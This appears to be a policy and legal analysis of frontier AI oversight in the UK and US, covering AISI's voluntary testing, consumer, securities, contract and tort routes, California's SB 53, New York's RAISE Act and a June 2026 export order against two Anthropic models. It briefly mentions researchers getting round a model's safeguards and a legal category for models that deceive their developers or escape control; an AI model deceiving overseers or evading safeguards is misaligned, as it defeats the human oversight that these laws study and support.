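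### AISI's legal status

Ministers founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within what was then the science department. No Act of Parliament created it or gives it powers. Kyle was therefore able to rename it the AI Security Institute by announcing the change at a conference in Munich, and he wrote to tell Onwurah's committee ten days later (Kyle 2025). He explained that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A later minister could change the focus again, or close the institute, without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

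Narayan (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, all "in voluntary collaboration" with their developers.

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). It had given AISI an earlier Mythos model in April. The Cabinet Office announced no measures in response. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports a spokesperson's statement that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex was more critical, saying that an institute that depends on voluntary participation "has no teeth", according to The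 Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

A single refusal may not amount to a policy, but it showed that AISI cannot make a developer hand over a copy of a model before release. AISI can ask again or have a minister ask. Once the model is on sale, AISI can test the public version under the developer's terms of use, like any other customer, and it can download an open-weight model. It can also warn ministers and publish what it finds. It cannot inspect a model that the developer uses only internally, delay a launch or impose a fine. Like CAISI, it has no say over release even when a developer cooperates.

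Ritchie expects companies to become less willing to consent to testing. AISI now gives them a useful free service, but as models become more dangerous, a developer that went ahead despite a warning from AISI might face a negligence claim if someone was hurt. That gives developers a reason not to ask for the test. Ritchie also concedes that a regulator could make companies warier of confiding in AISI, and would therefore keep the two bodies separate, with strict limits on what they share.

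The government may already be seeking some compulsory powers, though not in an AI bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, officials could insist on the access that AISI now has to request. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office repeated that the government would pass the bill. Its summary of the bill covered essential services, data centres and IT providers but did not mention AI developers.

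## The view that voluntary commitments and disclosure duties are enough

People who hold this view mostly accept that frontier models could do serious harm. They doubt that giving officials the power to forbid models would reduce the danger, and would rather rely on developers' own commitments, public scrutiny and ordinary law. Some would also make disclosure compulsory, as California has done.

### The case for relying on commitments

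The view's most powerful supporters are in the White House. President Trump said of the companies that signed the September accord that "they understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, described the accord as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). British ministers take a similar position, but mainly because they think a national law would be futile.

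Companies disagree about how much disclosure the law should require. Anthropic supported SB 53 and, according to CSIS, had offered legislators its own disclosure framework, limited to the largest developers. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

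Supporters argue that the science of measuring risk is too young to support a legal limit. Anthropic used its own danger thresholds for more than two years before acknowledging that they were more ambiguous than it had expected. If Congress had put those thresholds into a statute, companies would now face penalties based on a measure that its own designers found ambiguous. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and objected that a law aimed at the largest models might not cover smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

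Fixed rules also go out of date, and a company can revise its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California's legislators accepted part of this point. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year from January 2027 and recommend changes.

A third argument is that requiring approval before release delays useful work. America's AI Action Plan states that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes that line in criticising the administration's use of export controls in June 2026. The Commerce Department acted after a third party reported getting round the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model. According to R Street, a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the testers had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI"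 and called the government's response an "own goal". Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a rule that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders.

This is a good argument against cutting off everyone at once, but a weaker one against a staged release in which defenders get the model first, as planned in the June executive order. R Street also worries that once officials have a tool like this, they can use it against any company that "becomes inconvenient", without having to demonstrate harm.

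Finally, supporters point out that the law already punishes companies that hurt people. Trump made a similar argument when he said of the signatories that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". A developer that expects lawsuits and lost customers has a reason to be careful even without official instructions.

### If a developer ignores its own threshold

Suppose a developer's published policy says it will halt training and not release the model if tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Tests then show that a new model can do this. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the developer keeps training the model, uses it inside the company and prepares to sell it while the policy stays on its website.

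| Route | Who can bring a case | Usual result | Could it halt the model before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer law, deception | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Order to stop misleading people | Only indirectly |
| US consumer law, unfairness | FTC | Order to stop the practice | Possibly, but with little precedent |
| US securities law | Investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages or penalties | Very unlikely |
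| Contract | The other party to the contract | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Yes, if the promise is a term of the contract |
| Tort | People harmed or threatened with harm | Damages | Rarely |
| UK consumer law | Competition and Markets Authority, consumers | Directions, fines, refunds | Only indirectly |
| English misrepresentation law | A customer or investor who signed a contract | Cancellation or damages | No |

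#### Federal Trade Commission action

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A published threshold that the company is ignoring could well be deceptive, at least if the policy describes what the company does rather than what it hopes to do. The FTC has brought many such cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

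The remedy is weak because the company can end the deception by changing its words instead of its conduct. It could delete the promise, announce that it had done so and carry on with the model. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, only for breaking a later order.

The FTC's authority over unfair practices is a better fit for a dangerous product. The agency must show that a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury need only be likely, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, and it can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction. In 2023 it used its unfairness authority in a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. But a small chance of a catastrophe is not obviously a "likely"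 injury, and a model that is used only inside the company has no consumers.

Judges also expect the FTC to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it demanded reasonable data security without identifying what the company had to stop doing. An order to make a model "safe" might fail for the same reason. A threshold published by the developer could help, since the FTC could ask the court to hold the developer to its own stated limit.

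The FTC has been investigating two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation became public on 30 September, the day after the White House accord (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi 2026) reports that the subpoenas covered documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy, as well as marketing materials. The marketing materials would matter most in a deception case because they record what the companies told customers.

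On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

That warning suggests how the FTC could have more influence than its formal powers imply. Many of its cases end in a settlement, in which a company accepts duties that no statute imposes and faces heavy fines if it breaks them. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking an earlier privacy settlement. A developer's own threshold could similarly become binding, but only if the developer agreed to observe it in a settlement or lost in court.

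The investigation also shows that this route is slow, since the FTC was still collecting evidence in late October, months after it began. The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it investigates wrongdoing and then sues if it believes that someone has broken the law. Many frontier models would be on sale before that process finished. The choice of target is also political to some degree, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force.

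State attorneys general can use their states' consumer laws. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

#### Securities claims

A developer that sells shares must not mislead investors about anything important to them. In an ordinary fraud claim, investors must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The rule is stricter for a company listing its shares for the first time, as Anthropic is preparing to do. It can be liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if the falsehood was an honest mistake.

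Courts are reluctant to treat a company's statements of its ideals as factual claims. In 2017 a US federal appeals court rejected investors' fraud claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its published code of ethics, because the court considered the code aspirational. Investors suing an AI developer over a threshold with a defined test might have a stronger case, because such a threshold is more concrete than a code of ethics.

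Even a successful claim would compensate investors for a fall in the share price rather than protect the people the system puts at risk. The price might rise if the developer ignored its threshold and beat its rivals to market. The developer could also avoid liability to future investors by telling them that it had exceeded the threshold.

#### Contract

A safety policy addressed to the public is not normally a contract, because the company asks for nothing in return and its terms of service usually exclude other promises. English courts have enforced offers made to the whole world, most famously in 1893 against the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, which had promised £100 to anyone who used its flu remedy as directed and still fell ill. But that company had asked customers to do something in return. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on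 it and suffered as a result, but a member of the public would struggle to show this for a safety policy.

A threshold can become enforceable if a customer, an investor or a government writes it into an agreement with the developer. English judges will usually grant an injunction against someone who is about to break a clear contractual promise not to do something. The UK's AISI or its American counterpart CAISI could therefore ask a developer to promise, in its testing agreement, not to release a model above the threshold. This is the closest existing route to a real prohibition, but it depends on the developer's consent, and a developer that wanted to remain free to release such a model would refuse.

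#### Tort

In a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The threshold would be useful evidence because it proves that the developer had foreseen the danger. In most American states, though, breaking an internal rule does not by itself prove negligence. The claimant would also have to answer the developer's argument that the criminal who used the model to make the pathogen was to blame.

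Courts in both countries can sometimes prevent a threatened harm, but they generally require proof that it is imminent or very probable. Supporters of voluntary commitments argue against fixed rules because risk science is immature, but that immaturity would also make such proof very hard to supply, which weakens the argument that general law is enough. Compensation after a disaster is also limited by what the developer owns, and the damage from a large enough disaster could be many times greater.

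Tort law also gives developers an incentive to publish vague principles rather than precise thresholds, because a precise threshold would give future claimants better evidence.

#### UK consumer and misrepresentation law

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbids misleading information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can direct a company to stop and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first. This is quicker and harsher than the FTC's usual procedure. However, the ban covers only misleading information connected with selling to consumers, which excludes internal use and probably most sales to businesses. As in the United States, a company could comply by correcting the statement.

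A claim for misrepresentation needs a false statement of fact that persuaded the claimant to enter a contract. English courts have held since the 1880s that a person's present intention is a fact, although a promise about the future is not. A customer could therefore sue if, when the customer signed, the developer had already decided to ignore its threshold. The court could cancel the contract or award damages, but it would have no reason to stop the developer from supplying other customers.

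### Binding disclosure in California and New York

Except in contract, these routes treat the threshold as a statement that may have misled someone, and a company can withdraw a statement. California and New York have taken a halfway position by letting developers choose their own safety rules but requiring them to publish and follow them.

California and New York both first considered stronger legislation. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report that emphasised transparency, and the legislature then wrote SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, changed in a similar way after the legislature had passed it.

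| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Replaced by amendment | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million in total computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million |
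| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

#### SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1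 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

The developer in the example would therefore break the law if its framework contained the promise to halt. The size of the penalty would be uncertain, because the Act does not specify whether a month of continued training is one violation or thirty. The developer would break a separate rule if it made a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

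A developer whose model crosses a threshold in its own framework can avoid the consequences fairly easily. SB 53 allows 30 days for publishing a changed framework. Read literally, this would let the developer raise the threshold, continue with the model and tell the public up to 30 days later, though leaving the old version on its website in the meantime could be risky. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, but it can do so when it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

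SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its protections for whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the Act, or a substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Those protections could matter in the example, since staff might be the only people who knew that the model had crossed the line.

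The one plausible way to get an injunction against the model itself is through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop any unlawful business practice. SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact, so the Attorney General could argue that a developer that ignores its framework is acting unlawfully and that a judge should order it to comply. This argument appears to be untested, and the developer could still amend its framework. SB 1047 would have made this simpler by expressly letting the Attorney General seek an injunction.

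#### The RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the encyclopaedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or to replace its whole text with California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul and legislators then agreed that she would sign the original bill and they would amend it with a second one that adopted much of California's text.

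As a result, the version Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained the prohibition. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that it required developers to put safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deploying a frontier model. The later amendment removed the prohibition and cut the penalties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

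The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A large developer will have to follow its published framework, as in California, and review it at least once a year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

New York's law could become somewhat stricter than California's over time. It creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could demand more detailed reports, but it would have difficulty using regulation to restore a ban on release that the legislature had removed.

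### Whether developers keep their commitments

The record since 2025 is mixed. In passing SB 53, the California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers" were reporting consistently enough to protect the public. The first part of that finding gives some support to the view that voluntary commitments are enough.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can also point to a threshold that worked. Although no law required it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. Google, however, released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for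 major new models.

More often, companies have changed a promise before it could bind them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic had made a similar change before it dropped its promise to halt. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asserts that each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for regulation and names no cases, but the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic fit the description.

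Voluntary commitments are hard to rely on because companies tend to loosen their thresholds as competition increases, which is when the public would most want companies to observe them. A company that openly revises its policy has not lied to anyone, and sometimes it does so because it has learned something.

The White House accord will soon provide better evidence because it now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. It will be easy to verify that the labs have hired auditors, but harder to verify the quality of the audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the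 answer, since Schellman sells accredited audits of this kind. However, ARI agrees that an independent private market for such checks does not yet exist, and thinks the government should do them until one does.

### Why critics think disclosure is too weak

ARI mainly objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It wants mandatory standards set by the government and a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model that poses substantial risks to the public.

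Supporters of disclosure reasonably answer that legislators cannot write good standards without evidence, and that companies hold most of it. Officials could learn from compulsory reports which tests predict trouble and which safeguards fail, and could base any later prohibition on that evidence. Legislatures are also willing to pass disclosure laws. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

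This answer works best if small accidents come before large ones and developers have to report them. SB 53's reporting duty is limited, because three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require that someone has already suffered harm. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

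SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services can pass an alarming incident report to the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives neither any power to stop the model involved.

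## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order relying on a 2018 export statute, and within hours nobody could use two of Anthropic's frontier models. No California official could issue such an order under SB 53. The episode is the best evidence for the view that the government already has the powers it needs, although many export lawyers doubt that the statute allowed the order.

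### The case for using existing powers

Existing powers can take effect very quickly. An ordinary federal regulation takes months, but an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export, binds that company at once. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department could therefore act in June without new legislation from Congress.

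Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues from an export lawyer's point of view that if officials believe foreigners could use a model for hacking, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

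Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, a member asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler answered that developers now knew about the "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models if they bypassed the voluntary process in the June executive order, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

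The letter does well on some of the five tests for a binding rule. It named one company and two models, and it forbade unlicensed transfers to foreign nationals. A wilful breach of the export statute carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The letter may fall short on legal authority and review by a court.

### From the letter to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted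 to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's and Anthropic's differing accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic also disputes that the government ever made a genuine request, and describes a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details.

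Part of this disagreement is about what should justify action. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which asks whether a model adds to what attackers can already do, from a capability-based approach, which treats a dangerous ability as sufficient even if other models share it. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. This is good evidence under the incremental-risk approach, although it comes from an interested party, but it is irrelevant under the capability-based approach. The Commerce Department never published the standard it applied.

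The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An "in-country" transfer is one within a single foreign country. The licence requirement also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but employees on work visas do, including Anthropic's own.

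The letter therefore barred Anthropic from serving foreigners but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for all customers worldwide to comply.

Two more letters followed, and together the three changed the position like this:

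| Date of letter | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | Unchanged |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could vet its small group of users. Lutnick reserved the right in the second letter to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

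The 30 June letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

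Anthropic also said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to new models. These results support the view that existing powers suffice, because the order changed a developer's conduct within three weeks, which the Federal Trade Commission would have struggled to do. But Anthropic made the commitments by agreement, and no court could readily enforce them. The penalty for breaking them is another letter, which the department can send whenever it chooses.

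### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority the letter cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires the Commerce Secretary to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies" and allows interim controls. The text, which LegalFix reproduces, gives the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export", which is a good description of an is-informed letter. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

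The same sentence creates a problem for the government, because it covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads a regular process in which several departments identify such technologies. That process must include a public comment period. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence, but asking for comments on a whole field is very different from identifying two models released three days earlier.

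Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised this point within a week. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, on what basis it could bypass that process. At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review was required. He explained that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Kessler's answer addressed licensing but did not explain when, if ever, the government identified the models as an emerging technology.

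The provision's text ties interim controls to identified technology, although the government could reasonably argue from the provision's purpose that such controls would be pointless if officials had to finish a slow process first.

The other ground is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It requires a licence when an exporter knows an item is going to military intelligence in countries including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter if it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item to such a use.

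This ground does not depend on the identification process, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, and the letter reached well beyond them, covering even a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese hospital. BIS could argue that a buyer in a friendly country might pass access on, but the same argument would apply to almost any export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

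### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting an item that the regulations control. When a person in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the text goes to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer but not the model's weights.

For users abroad, the letter relied on a definition of export that covers sending or taking an item out of the United States. A developer that copied its weights to a data centre in Frankfurt would plainly be sending something abroad, but when it uses a server in Oregon to answer a question from Frankfurt, it sends only the answer.

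To cover foreign nationals inside the country, the department needed the deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13, which treats a release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. In export law, "release" means revealing technology or source code, rather than putting a product on the market. This can happen by letting a foreign person inspect an item or by passing on the information in speech or writing.

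Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not fit that definition, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Mayer Brown identifies three advisory opinions in which BIS did so, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

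Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered software that people use over the internet. The bill helps the department's critics but does not settle the matter, because legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

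#### Object code and distillation

The department's most promising reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models in this way. The department might argue that access to a model amounts to release if enough of its answers can transfer its capabilities to another model.

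The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with a comparison to older software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reverse-engineer object code to recover source code. The essay argues that there is likewise no good reason to treat access to a model as a release merely because someone might distil it.

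The comparison is persuasive but inexact, because distillation seems to be a common practice rather than a remote possibility. Even so, distillation is a reason to limit mass querying, not ordinary use such as an engineer asking for help with a spreadsheet, which does not extract a model.

#### Published software

The regulations exclude published software (15 C.F.R. 734.7), which the Harvard Law Review essay calls "a plausible out" for Anthropic. This argument seems weak, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but none could obtain a copy. The exclusion matters far more for open-weight models. Once a developer has lawfully published a model's weights, BIS has little left to control, and an order issued before publication would raise First Amendment questions.

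#### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory. Export law defines technology to include information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and controlled items include some software for carrying out cyberattacks. A model's answer that supplied such information might therefore itself be technology. This theory avoids the argument over release, since the user obviously receives the answer.

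The letter did not make this argument. It named the models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items they would help someone develop or use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that users have, at most, potential access to an answer the model has not yet produced. The theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed, such as a ban on giving foreigners working attack code. Rozenshtein acknowledges that to justify a ban on every foreign user, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

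The department's authority was probably strongest over the foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself" and notes that a control limited to them would not affect ordinary users. Such a control could also have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. The 26 June letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5, so the department soon gave up part of the control it could most easily have defended.

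Rozenshtein called the authority "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the text of the letter was public. Later analyses, which could quote the letter, are more sceptical. Judging by the published arguments, the bar on ordinary foreign users more likely than not exceeds the regulations as BIS has interpreted them. BIS could change its interpretation, but it would have to explain how a model's answer reveals the technology that produced it.

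### How far a court can review the order

A doubtful order can still be effective if it is hard to challenge. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most decisions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS therefore did not have to invite comments before sending the letter. More importantly, a company cannot sue on the usual grounds that the agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence.

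A company can still argue that the order violated the Constitution or that officials clearly exceeded their authority under the statute. The second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend Commerce's blacklisting of a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its authority. A developer could also defy an order and defend itself at the hearing the statute preserves for civil penalty cases, but few companies would risk prosecution to get that hearing.

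Anthropic complied with the letter and did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion filed its complaint on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and argued that the order exceeded the export statute. Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) adds that Legion wanted access restored during the case to save its business from destruction.

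A week later the department withdrew the controls, which removed the need for urgent relief. No court appears to have ruled on the suit since, so the central question about remote access remains open. Legion could argue that the case still matters because the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but the government would probably answer that there is no longer an order to vacate.

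In August a federal judge in California ruled on a different national security measure against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon's earlier designation of the company as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling did not concern export controls, but it suggests that a developer could have some success in court with evidence that officials singled it out for the wrong reasons.

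### The effect on OpenAI's next release

The letter also influenced OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, and two smaller models. It limited the first release to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the government requested this limit after two White House offices raised concerns, and that officials would approve customers case by case.

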